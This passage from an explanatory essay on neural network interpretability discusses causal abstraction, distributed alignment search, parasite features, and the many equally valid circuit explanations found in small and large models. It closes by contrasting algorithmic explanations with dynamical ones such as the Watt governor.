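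Geiger and colleagues are willing to say that the circuit implements the algorithm of checking each pair and then comparing the results, because the re-description gives someone full control over the circuit in the algorithm's terms. They don't think it follows that the algorithm explains much about the circuit. That seems a generous use of "implementation", and it becomes more generous as more translations are allowed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, every network matches every algorithm if translations are unrestricted. Most researchers allow only rotations or other linear maps.

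### Searching for the rotation

In the 20-degree example, we knew which rotation to undo. For a trained network, Geiger, Wu and colleagues find a rotation with distributed alignment search. The researcher first picks an algorithm, a layer of the network, and the number of coordinates each variable may occupy. The search then adjusts only the rotation $R$, while the network and the algorithm stay fixed.

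Each step takes a base and a source and runs the network on both. Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the layer's values in the two runs, and let $P$ be the operation that keeps the coordinates assigned to one variable and sets the others to zero. The method replaces $h_b$ with

$$h'=R^{-1}\big[(I-P)\,R\,h_b+P\,R\,h_s\big]$$

In other words, it rotates both sets of values, swaps in the source's coordinates for that variable, and rotates back. The network then finishes its run from $h'$. If its output differs from the algorithm's after the same interchange, gradient descent adjusts $R$ to reduce the difference. The final score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the proportion of interchanges on which the network and the algorithm agree.

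Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried this on a network with three ReLU layers they had trained on the two-pairs task. Each object was a list of random numbers, and the network got every answer right, including on objects that were not in its training data. They compared three algorithms. One stores both "do they match?" results, another stores only the result for the first pair, and the last stores the identity of the first object and leaves all the comparisons to the final step. The table gives scores for the first layer, where guessing would score about 0.5.

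| Stored by the algorithm | Best groups of neurons | After a learned rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Both match results | 0.60 | 0.88 to 1.00 |
| First match result only | 0.64 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.50 | 0.49 to 0.52 |

The ranges cover networks with 16 or 32 neurons per layer and different numbers of coordinates per variable. When the researchers looked for the assignment of whole neurons closest to the learned rotation, the algorithm that stores both results scored only 0.73. So the network computes whether each pair matches, but it doesn't keep the results in separate neurons. The high scores for the algorithm that stores only one result are expected, because it is a less detailed version of the algorithm that stores both.

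A flexible search can find patterns that aren't really there, so the researchers also ran it on untrained networks with random weights. The score rose above chance only when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16 input numbers, which gave the search far more random structure to exploit. The search alone is therefore unlikely to have produced the perfect score in a 16-neuron layer. However, the scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the same examples the search used to fit the rotation.

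They also checked whether the "match" coordinates merely stored the two objects and left the comparison for later. If so, a second rotation should be able to separate out the first object, but it scored only 0.50 or 0.51. The result was different for BERT, an early language model that they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. A variable for "the first word implies the second", as "dog" implies "mammal", reached a perfect score. But its coordinates split almost perfectly into one part for each word, so they stored the two words rather than a judgment about them.

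The original method needs a person to choose the number of coordinates. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a version that learns this number during the search, which makes the method practical for larger language models. But if a layer encodes more concepts than it has neurons, no rotation can give every concept its own coordinate. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) gives the example of three concepts stored as three directions in a plane. The directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so we can't treat the concepts as three independent settings.

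### What a perfect score leaves open

The BERT result shows that a perfect score can mislead about what a network stores. One reason is that the score is based only on outputs. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that the score ignores the algorithm's variables and the connections between them, and that researchers have to propose a complete algorithm before studying the network. The score also depends on which interchanges they try. They can test all of them when there are 256 combinations, but they can only test a sample for a language model, and *PLOT* (2026) notes that high accuracy on a sample doesn't establish an exact abstraction.

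More worryingly, the intervention itself may create the effect. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model that correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are". Suppose we add a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female, and connect it to nothing. The model behaves exactly as before, and gender has no influence on its verbs.

Suppose the new neuron is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". On the direction that controls the verb, positive values produce a plural, and both words have the value −0.5 because they are singular. A rotation can turn the diagonal between the new neuron and the verb direction into a single coordinate. If we copy that coordinate from a "woman" sentence into a "man" sentence, the gender value goes from −1 to 0 and the verb value goes from −0.5 to 0.5, so the model outputs "the man are". The intervention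 makes it look as if gender controls the verb, but only the rotation links the two.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They found parasite features in models trained on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition by running distributed alignment search with linear maps. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful description, even if the maps are only rotations. The unused variable $D_1$ in the two-pairs circuit is similar. In both cases, the translation joins something that carries unused information to something that affects the output.

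One response is to require not only correct results but also that each step of the algorithm, taken separately, correspond to a piece of the network. Lorenz and Tull (2026) define this stronger relation in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*. They say that it is not yet known how often typical abstractions meet this standard, and that researchers have not agreed on which of the many existing definitions to use in which situation.

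### How many errors an algorithm may make

A perfect match is rare outside small examples, so approximate abstraction replaces the yes-or-no condition with a number that measures how closely the network matches the algorithm. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues build this number from three choices: a measure of how far the translated result is from the algorithm's prediction, a probability for each intervention, and a way of summarising the results, such as the average or the worst case. Interchange intervention accuracy is the version that scores each output as right or wrong and takes the average.

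These choices can change the verdict a lot. Suppose a system adds whole numbers, and we describe it with an algorithm that ignores the units and adds only the tens. For 17 + 25, the algorithm gives 30, but the tens in the true sum, 42, amount to 40. The algorithm is off by 10 whenever the units carry, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of final digits. We could say that it is off by 4.5 on average, off by 10 at worst, or exactly right 55% of the time.

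We can't tell from a number of this kind how many errors are too many. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) counts an algorithm as an interpretation of part of a network if the outputs of the two differ by less than a chosen tolerance. It adds that any part of a network is a perfect interpretation of itself, though not a useful one. So we can always remove the errors by making the description more detailed, up to the full list of weights.

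This causes a problem for claims about what a network represents. In the 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for an internal state to represent something: it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state could be wrong. Whether the third condition is met seems to depend on which algorithm we use to describe the network. Suppose the network treats two different objects as the same and gives a bad answer. If we describe it with an algorithm that distinguishes the objects and matches the network only approximately, the network seems to have misrepresented them. But we could also write a more complicated algorithm that includes the mistake as one of its rules. That algorithm matches the network perfectly, and under it the network hasn't misrepresented anything.

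The four-input network can illustrate both descriptions. If its inputs can be whole numbers from 0 to 200 instead of just zeros and ones, one possible input is (0, 200, 0, 1). Neither pair matches, so the answer should be "yes". But the distances within the pairs are 200 and 1, and $199-0.99\times 201=0.01$, so the network outputs "no". We could say that it usually checks whether each pair matches, but wrongly treated 0 and 1 as a match because the other distance was so large. Or we could say that it finds the two distances and outputs "no" if one is more than 199 times the other. The first description is wrong for 1,600 of about 1.6 billion inputs, or one in a million, while the second is always right and doesn't involve a mistaken match.

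Geiger and colleagues say that, strictly speaking, a network implements the algorithm that fits it perfectly. They offer two reasons why the simpler, less accurate algorithm might still explain more. The larger system containing the network may tend to correct the bad answers as errors, which would make the simple algorithm a kind of target. Or the simple algorithm may be a better guide to new cases.

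The choice depends on more than the error rate. The perfect description of the four-input network is hardly longer than the one with errors, so anyone who expects large numbers should prefer it. If the 1,600 exceptions had no pattern, a perfect description would have to list them one by one, and most people would sensibly keep the short algorithm and accept one error in a million. An algorithm with errors explains a network to the extent that it is much shorter than a perfect description and still right about the cases we care about, including new ones.

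Some evidence suggests that causal variables help predict a model's behaviour on new cases. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to locate variables in language models, then used those variables to predict the models' behaviour on variants of a task. For instance, a model might have to decide whether a price lies between two numbers, with the price given in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. The models tended to answer correctly when they processed the new input with an algorithm they already had.

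### Implementation as ease of learning

In *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, the philosopher John Morrison (2024) doubts that looking for matching parts will get very far. He argues that researchers have found such parts for only a few tasks in a few networks, perhaps because most networks don't have them. Inputs and outputs alone aren't enough to identify the algorithm either. A network that turns 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10 might double its input and then add two, or add one and then double, and both methods give the same result for every number.

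Morrison proposes to define a network's algorithm by how quickly the network learns other tasks. A network that computes $2x+2$ needs one adjustment to learn $4x+2$, since only the multiplier changes, but two to learn $4x+4$. A network that computes $2(x+1)$ needs two adjustments to learn $4x+2$, which is $4(x+\tfrac12)$, but only one to learn $4x+4$, which is $4(x+1)$. A network that has memorised its four answers has to change each of them for either task, so neither should be quicker to learn.

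To illustrate this, Morrison trained two small networks, identical except for their random starting weights, on $2x+2$, then trained them further on six other formulas. One network learned formulas such as $4x+4$ and $8x+8$ faster, and the other learned formulas such as $4x+2$ and $8x+2$ faster. By Morrison's definition, the first network doesn't implement $2x+2$ but might implement $2(x+1)$, while the second doesn't implement $2(x+1)$ but might implement $2x+2$. Two networks are too few to show how often the definition gives clear results. Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters develop the idea into a general method in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*.

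Causal abstraction can't make this distinction. If some neuron holds $x+1$, then subtracting one and doubling gives $2x$, and a map from neurons to variables can include those steps. Any intervention on the neuron then fits both algorithms, so the network implements both. Whether that is a defect depends on the purpose of the explanation. The two algorithms give the same predictions about what the network will do with its present weights, but different predictions about which changes to it would be easy.

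On Morrison's account, a network's algorithm depends on its learning rule, an awkward consequence that Morrison accepts as less objectionable than it first looks. Two networks with identical weights would respond identically to every input and intervention, yet they could count as implementing different algorithms because different rules would update them in future. Learning speed is therefore a poor test of how a finished network produces its outputs, though it may be a good way to predict what further training will do.

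## Whether every network can be matched to every algorithm

A claim that a network implements an algorithm is informative only if the network could have failed to implement it. Some definitions of implementation are so loose that every network implements every algorithm. Philosophers noticed this problem in theories of computation in the 1980s. A 2025 theorem showed that causal abstraction has the same problem unless researchers restrict their alignment maps, the functions that translate a network's activations into an algorithm's variables.

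### Rocks, walls and lookup tables

According to early theories of implementation, a physical system implemented a program as long as its states could be paired with the program's states so that the paired states occurred in the same order. In books published in 1988 and 1992, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, by this standard, almost any object would implement almost any computation.

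Suppose a machine alternates between two states over four seconds: A, B, A, B. In the same four seconds, a rock in the sun warms slightly and passes through four physical states, $p_1$ to $p_4$. If "A" means "$p_1$ or $p_3$" and "B" means "$p_2$ or $p_4$", the rock also goes through A, B, A, B. Longer definitions of the same kind match the rock to a run of any program. Searle's example was a wall that runs a word processor.

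David Chalmers replied in 1996 that for an object to implement a program, their states must match both in the sequence that actually occurs and in those that would have followed from other starting states. He also required each component of the program's state to correspond to a separate part of the object, with the same causal relations among the parts as among the components.

The requirement about other starting states is easy to meet if the program's states aren't divided into components. Imagine a box with a clock and a dial that stays where it is set. Each dial setting represents a starting state. For any program that takes no further input, a lookup table can match each dial setting and clock reading to the state the program would have reached by then. These matches are correct for every dial setting, but the table does all the computing instead of the box.

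Geiger and colleagues see causal abstraction as a more precise version of Chalmers's account. Each variable of the algorithm gets its own coordinates in the network, and interchange interventions test what would have happened if the variable had taken another value. These requirements seem strict enough to rule out rocks and boxes as implementations of the algorithm.

### A theorem about unrestricted maps

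Sutter and colleagues proved that it isn't enough if the alignment map can be any reversible function. Their theorem covers a network and an algorithm that meet five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Every layer still identifies the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
3. From every layer, some choice of activations leads to each possible output.
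4. The network has room for the algorithm: a neuron for each variable, in the right order, and at least one spare neuron in every layer.
5. The network solves the task, so it agrees with the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

Some alignment map then makes the network match the algorithm under every interchange intervention, including interventions on several variables at once. Geiger and colleagues sum this up by saying that every network implements every algorithm. Condition 5 narrows this claim considerably, because the algorithm must solve a task that the network already performs correctly.

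Conditions 2 and 3 are fairly plausible. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, almost surely meets condition 2 if its weights are random and its numbers have unlimited precision. Condition 3 can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, but in practice these models seem able to produce every output.

The four-input network for the two-pairs task illustrates the proof. It can't implement the rival algorithm that compares the first input with the third and the second with the fourth, because its first hidden layer loses the information about whether those inputs match. The network fails condition 2, and no map can recover the lost information.

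We now add four neurons to that layer, each of which copies one of the four input values and connects to nothing afterwards. The network's outputs stay the same, but the layer's activations now determine the full input. Let $E_1$ record whether the first and third input values match, and $E_2$ whether the second and fourth do. We re-describe the layer by $E_1$, $E_2$ and the full input.

Interchange interventions can combine any of the 16 inputs with either value of $E_1$ and either value of $E_2$, which makes 64 combinations. Ordinary runs produce 16 of them, and the map has to translate those into the layer's actual activations. The other 48 occur only under intervention, so we can translate them however we like, as long as no two share a translation.

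For the input (0, 0, 0, 0), $E_1$ and $E_2$ are both 1. If we set $E_1$ to 0, they differ, so the rival algorithm predicts "no". We translate this combination into 0, 0, 1, 0 for the original hidden neurons, from which the network outputs 0.01, meaning "no". We also put an unused number, such as 7, in one of the copying neurons to keep the translation distinct. After 47 more entries like this, the rival algorithm passes every interchange test.

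As in the example of the box with the dial, the layer stores the input and the map contains the answers. The general proof builds the map one layer at a time. Condition 2 guarantees that each layer still holds enough information to work out the algorithm's variables, and condition 3 guarantees that suitable activations exist for every combination that the network never produces by itself.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

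The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that it can be learned from examples, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of different complexity. The simplest used the neurons as they are, the next allowed linear maps such as rotations, and the most complex were small reversible neural networks of up to ten layers.

On the two-pairs task, how well a trained network matched the obvious algorithm depended on the choice of map. Linear maps matched it well in the early layers and much worse in the third, which would suggest that the network compares the pairs early and then discards the results. With non-linear maps, the scores were close to perfect in all three layers. The most complex map also scored over 80% on a network with random weights, where guessing scores about 50%.

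The researchers could not match the network to one algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object in a variable. Even the non-linear maps stayed near 50%. Further experiments suggested that the layer did contain the object's identity, but that the maps were too small to extract it.

They also tested language models from the Pythia family on indirect object identification. In this task, a model is given the start of a sentence, such as "Ana and Tom found a coin, and Tom gave it to", and should continue with "Ana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and it outputs the other person's name.

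Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million weights, learned the task. But the non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, and could also match it, less accurately, to the trained models that had failed to learn the task. The theorem doesn't cover these untrained and failed models because they don't meet condition 5. The maps must have supplied an ability that these models lacked.

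The 410-million-weight model began to perform the task after about 3,000 training steps. The table shows how well maps of different complexity matched the algorithm to the model before and after that point.

| Alignment map | Match during training |
|---|---|
| Linear | Roughly follows the model's own accuracy, and comes close to perfect only at the end |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | Becomes perfect as training continues |
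| Non-linear, 4 layers | Near-perfect except for a dip around step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 8 layers | Near-perfect at every step, including before training |

So we learn almost nothing about the model from the score of the most complex map, but training does change how complex the map has to be. A simple map is enough for the trained model, while the untrained one requires a map complex enough to do the task itself. An account of implementation should be able to use this difference.

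### Charging for the map

One option is to count the map's complexity against the explanation. In the four-input example, the map has 48 made-up entries of eight activations each, or 384 numbers, while the original network has only 36 weights. With the map included, the description of the rival algorithm is longer than a list of the weights, so it is no longer a short explanation.

This works less well for learned maps. A map can be small compared with a language model and still be large enough to solve a simple task by itself, such as tracking which of two people gave something away. We would need to know how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy justifies.

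Sutter and colleagues see no principled answer. They compare the problem to an older debate about probes, small models that researchers train to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn to compute the property itself rather than read it from the network. Researchers proposed remedies, including control tasks that measure how much a probe can memorise and scores that take into account a probe's description length, but never agreed on one.

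When matching a network to an algorithm, researchers usually allow any linear map and forbid all others. One reason is that the later layers of a network begin with linear operations, so they can easily use information that is available linearly. Geiger and colleagues also cite linear structure in tasks including arithmetic, grammar and factual recall, and wrote in 2025 that they knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model.

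But networks may not store everything linearly. Csordás and colleagues found that small recurrent networks can remember a sequence of symbols by storing each symbol's position as an order of magnitude, which a linear map can't separate. Researchers who allow only linear maps will miss such a variable and may wrongly conclude that the network lacks that step. If they also allow non-linear maps, they risk finding steps that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They lean towards linear maps for the Pythia model because the maps' scores track the model's ability, but they say they can't justify this formally. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task.

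### Parasite features

Linear maps can also point to steps that the network doesn't perform, as when the unused gender neuron seemed to control the verb. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that this can happen under fairly ordinary conditions.

Let $u$ be a coordinate that separates inputs by some property, here the subject's gender, and let $t$ be a coordinate that steers the output, here towards a plural verb. We can describe the same layer by $u$ and $t-ku$, where $k$ is any fixed number. That is a reversible linear change. If we copy $u$ from a source sentence into a base sentence and hold $t-ku$ fixed, $t$ has to change as well:

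$$t'=t_{\text{base}}+k\,(u_{\text{source}}-u_{\text{base}})$$

The intervention on gender now moves the verb.

For a perfect score, $k$ must be large enough to change the verb when the genders differ and small enough to leave it unchanged when they don't. Suppose $u$ lies between −1.05 and −0.95 for men and between 0.95 and 1.05 for women. Suppose also that $t$ lies between −0.6 and −0.5 in every sentence, that values below −0.2 give a singular verb, and that values above 0.2 give a plural verb.

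Copying from a woman to a man raises $u$ by at least 1.9, and $t$ may have to rise by 0.8, so $k$ must be more than about 0.42. Copying between two people of the same gender changes $u$ by at most 0.1, and $t$ can safely rise by 0.3, so $k$ must be less than 3. Any value in between works. In general, a suitable $k$ exists if the two groups are far enough apart and each is compact enough. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove a similar result for rotations, under stricter conditions.

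They then looked for parasites in real models, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. In a Pythia model with a billion weights, the search produced a feature that made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. This parasite is harmless because nobody would seriously propose that algorithm, and the model doesn't follow it in ordinary use.

The addition result is more worrying because the algorithm is plausible. Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion weights, adds two-digit numbers correctly 99.1% of the time. It might do this with a variable for carrying the one, a hypothesis taken from a published benchmark for interpretability methods. The ones digits carry in 27 + 64 = 91 but not in 18 + 11 = 29. If the model uses a carry variable, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81.

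Rotations alone had failed to find a variable in Llama for whether a sum has a carry, but a slightly more flexible map succeeded. Sutter, Yao and colleagues then examined the two coordinates that the map had picked out, whereas many researchers would have reported from its success that the model carries the one. One diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without one, but moving along the other diagonal changed the answer by ten. With a genuine feature, such as the one for whether a subject is singular or plural, the same direction separates the inputs and steers the output.

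With both coordinates deleted, Llama still got 98.8% of the sums right. A model that relied on them for carrying should have failed on many more. Deleting two random coordinates left accuracy at about 99.12% ± 0.13, so the extra drop may not be due to chance, but it is tiny. This is strong evidence that the coordinates play no role, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. Llama could also still have a carry variable that it represents non-linearly.

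Charging for complexity doesn't help here. The extra linear map has only four numbers, and the proposed algorithm is short and familiar.

### Demanding generalisation

Geiger and colleagues keep their permissive definition of implementation despite the theorem, but ask more of a good explanation. People want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after further training, and hardly ever want to explain one fixed list of behaviours. The tasks that interest them also rarely have precise boundaries.

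Suppose a child performs the two-pairs task with shapes and faces. If the child really judges whether each pair matches and then compares the judgments, we should expect the child to succeed with shapes and arrows too, as long as the child can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. An explanation is useful when it predicts such cases correctly. The lookup map for the four-input network only has entries for zeros and ones, so it makes no predictions about other inputs.

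An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. Their maps for indirect object identification scored well on sentences that weren't in the training data, but poorly when the test sentences used a different set of names. The maps had learned something about particular names instead of a general way to find the giver.

Geiger and colleagues also stress that the maps the theorem promises were hard to learn. This was true for the variable representing the first object's identity, but not for indirect object identification, where the maps fitted untrained models perfectly. Those maps also passed when tested on new sentences, and failed only when the sentences used new names.

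Parasite features are harder to catch by testing on held-out examples. Sutter, Yao and colleagues tested on such examples, and the method kept working because new sentences also have subjects with genders. A simpler check is to compare the algorithm's output with the model's. The agreement parasite fails this check because its algorithm predicts that the model will write "the woman are", but the model doesn't. The carry algorithm passes because it gives the right sums.

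The map therefore has to generalise to new kinds of intervention as well as new inputs. If the network uses an algorithm that carries the one, we can predict what should happen when we delete the carry, but deleting the coordinates the search had found did not have the predicted effect. When a search adjusts its map to succeed at one type of intervention, that success is little evidence that the map will work for others.

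### Thousands of perfect explanations for XOR

Even a rule that excluded every contrived map might leave several incompatible explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks small enough that they could list every candidate.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, which they trained to compute XOR. They searched for explanations in two ways. The first starts with circuits, parts of the network that researchers take to be responsible for some behaviour. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. Then they looked for ways to read each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", so that the gates were consistent with one another.

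They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent readings each, or 45,543 explanations in total.

The other way starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that match its variables under interchange interventions. Even without counting negligible variations, 56 formulas for XOR would fit in a network of this depth. The researchers tried only two of them, "$a$ or $b$, but not both" and "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$". Both matched the network perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether. The matches used no rotation or learned map, so this problem is separate from the one in the theorem.

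As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match to an algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit.

In these totals, Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in different neurons as a different explanation. That is reasonable for someone who wants to edit the network, but excessive for someone who only wants to know its method. XOR also has just four noise-free inputs, so an explanation has few cases to match. When the researchers trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to about four. Richer tasks may allow fewer competing explanations.

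They may allow more than one. The researchers trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone, which were small enough to search, contained 3,209 valid circuits.

A circuit that can compute XOR when the rest of the network is removed isn't necessarily the part that computes it in the intact network. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, which also requires an explanation to justify what it leaves out. They doubt that simplicity alone would be enough to choose between explanations, since it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different one because it has one more neuron.

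Perhaps we don't need a single explanation. Physicists can describe the same motion with either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities and make identical predictions. If all the explanations of a network predict its behaviour and help people control it, one could choose whichever is most convenient. But explanations that locate the computation in different neurons can imply different answers about which neurons we could delete without harm, and then at most one of them is right about the whole network.

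### When two explanations count as one

If we accept many explanations, we need to know which of them really disagree. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) answer this for algorithms whose variables each have their own block of coordinates. They prove that reversible changes within a block are always harmless, and so is reordering the coordinates while keeping track of which block each belongs to. Any change that isn't a combination of these breaks at least one algorithm that could be built on the blocks.

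For example, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be zeros or ones, each its own block, and replace $x_1$ with a new variable $y_1$ that is 1 when $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ. This loses no information, but the intervention "set $x_1$ to 0" becomes "copy $x_2$ into $y_1$", which doesn't set $y_1$ to a fixed value. We also need both $y_1$ and $x_2$ to recover $x_1$.

This lets us treat many alignment maps as one explanation, because they differ only in how they label the inside of a block. It doesn't help us choose between maps that use different blocks, and those include most of the rival locations for XOR.

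*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a broader criterion, under which two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every network, so the researchers create variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They then test whether the internal representations of one network's variants are as similar to those of the other network as they are to each other. The test gives a score from 0 to 1.

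They tried this on networks that detect whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting network and one counting network averaged 0.01. On indirect object identification, pairs of models averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two families. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

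The method can show that two networks work alike before anyone knows how either works. But it measures similarity by how well a linear map turns one network's representations into the other's, so it relies on the same assumption about linear representation that the theorem called into question.

Studies of circuits in language models differ on how much the variety matters. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D and later has to continue A B C with D. They varied only how common the tokens (words or word pieces) were. The circuits had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger, so the models seemed to handle rare and common tokens differently.

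However, connections that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency range also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal values between common and rare items had no reliable effect. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. The tests found two mechanisms in those models. The researchers conclude that the search had drawn different samples from a set of interchangeable circuits.

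Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached the opposite result for GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. Mahale kept the model and task fixed and varied analysis settings, such as how to disable a connection and how to score a circuit, using only settings from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections, and their behaviour agreed barely more than expected by chance. About 48% of the circuits lay mainly in the model's early layers and 44% mainly in its late layers, so two competent analysts could easily reach contradictory conclusions about where the model does the task.

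Among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs differed in a simple summary of each circuit's location and size, compared with 42% for randomly chosen circuits, so the circuits were not random. Some of the disagreement may also come from incomplete circuits. A third of the circuits contained only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and two fragments of the same mechanism can have no connections in common.

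## Explanation by dynamics instead of by algorithm

A system can have a short and accurate high-level explanation that isn't an algorithm. Astronomers explain the orbits of planets with equations for how positions and velocities change, without assuming that the planets follow a program. If trained networks are like this, the search for algorithms could fail even though the networks have a simpler explanation than a list of their weights.

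A dynamical system is a set of quantities that change over time according to fixed rules. *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* quotes the philosopher Tim van Gelder and the linguist Robert Port as saying that dynamical and computational systems are "fundamentally different kinds of systems". Van Gelder's main example is a part of a steam engine.

### The Watt governor

A steam engine speeds up when its load drops or its steam pressure rises, so something has to keep adjusting the throttle valve. A program could do it like this:

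1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they are the same, go back to step 1. If not, measure the steam pressure, calculate how much it should change, and calculate how far to turn the valve.
4. Turn the valve and go back to step 1.

The Watt governor does the job with a vertical spindle that the flywheel turns. Two hinged arms hang from the spindle, each with a metal ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage closes the valve. When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. The angle $\theta$ between the arms and the spindle obeys

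$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2}=(n\omega)^2\cos\theta\sin\theta-\frac{g}{l}\sin\theta-r\frac{d\theta}{dt}$$

where $\omega$ is the engine's speed, $n$ the gearing between engine and spindle, $l$ the length of the arms, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, and $r$ the friction at the hinges. The first term comes from the rotation, which throws the arms outwards. The second is gravity pulling them down, and the third is friction slowing them.

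The arms come to rest where the first two terms cancel, at $\cos\theta=g/(l\,(n\omega)^2)$. If they are half a metre long and the spindle turns once a second, they settle at about 60 degrees. At 1.1 turns a second they settle at about 66 degrees, which closes the valve a little further. The engine's speed has its own equation, which includes the valve opening, so the arm angle and the engine speed continuously affect each other.

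Van Gelder argues that the governor doesn't follow the program because it has no symbols for speed or pressure and does no calculations with them. It has no separate acts of measuring, comparing and adjusting, and therefore no order among them. It also has no separate part for each of those jobs.

The point about symbols is open to dispute. The angle of the arms meets the three conditions that Geiger and colleagues adopt for an internal state to represent something: it carries information about the engine's speed, the valve depends on it, and it can be wrong, since the arms take a moment to respond to a sudden change. Van Gelder replies that the angle matches the speed only once everything has settled, and that "represents" is too simple a word for how the two continuously change each other until then.

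The point about steps is stronger, because no part of the governor ever compares the actual speed with the desired one. The desired speed exists only in how someone set up the linkage.

Because the governor has no separate steps, we should also predict different failures. A program that measures the speed once a second can miss a surge between measurements, while a governor with too little friction overshoots and makes the engine speed up and slow down repeatedly. The equation predicts the overshoot because it includes friction, $r$, which has no counterpart in the four-step program.

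The equation also has only a few constants and no terms for the atoms in the arms, and it would hold for a governor made of brass or steel. It therefore describes the governor at the level where Marr placed algorithms, between what a device is for and what it is made of.

### What makes a process algorithmic

In the essay series *What is computational neuroscience?*, Brette argues that being able to simulate a model of the brain on a computer doesn't make the model an algorithm. People who think it does are confusing the model with its simulation. To simulate the governor, a computer might recalculate the angle every hundredth of a second or every thousandth. These are different algorithms for simulating the same governor, which itself has no time steps.

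Brette concludes that a dynamical system is "not generically algorithmic". To find an algorithm in one, we would have to match some of its states with variables and the paths between those states with operations. We would also need more than one operation, because saying only that the system turns its input into its output doesn't describe any steps. Finding an algorithm is easier when signals flow in one direction, because in a loop it is hard to say where one operation ends and the next begins.

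In a later essay, Brette compares a row of dominoes with a tent. Physics determines what happens when you push either one, but only the dominoes respond in a sequence of separate events, because the tent's ropes and fabric all pull on one another at once. Brette thinks brains are more like the tent, though some of what they do may have an algorithmic description at a fairly abstract level.

Brette classes deep learning networks as algorithmic, on the grounds that they map inputs to outputs and are not dynamical systems. A network that runs one layer after another does have discrete steps, but any list of matrices is an algorithm in that sense. The classification leaves open whether the numbers between the steps correspond to variables in some shorter procedure. Recurrent networks are harder to classify because they have loops as well as steps.

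### Rules that hold only approximately

Another reason to doubt that networks follow algorithms concerns precision. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) set out a theory of thinking based on neural networks, an approach called connectionism. At the time, most cognitive scientists modelled thought as a program that manipulates symbols, such as words, for familiar concepts. Smolensky proposed that in a network each concept is a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns.

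One network of the period turned English verbs into the past tense. We would describe its task with words such as "go" and "went", but its units represented fine details of sound, such as a rounded vowel between two other kinds of sound. The equations for the units are exact, but a rule about whole words has to summarise the combined effect of many units, and Smolensky expected such rules to be incomplete, informal or imprecise.

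A symbolic program should describe people well when they consciously follow instructions one at a time, but only roughly when they use intuitive skills such as fluent speech. Smolensky compares the symbolic level to classical mechanics, which is very useful, and the level below it to quantum mechanics, which explains where classical mechanics works and where it fails.

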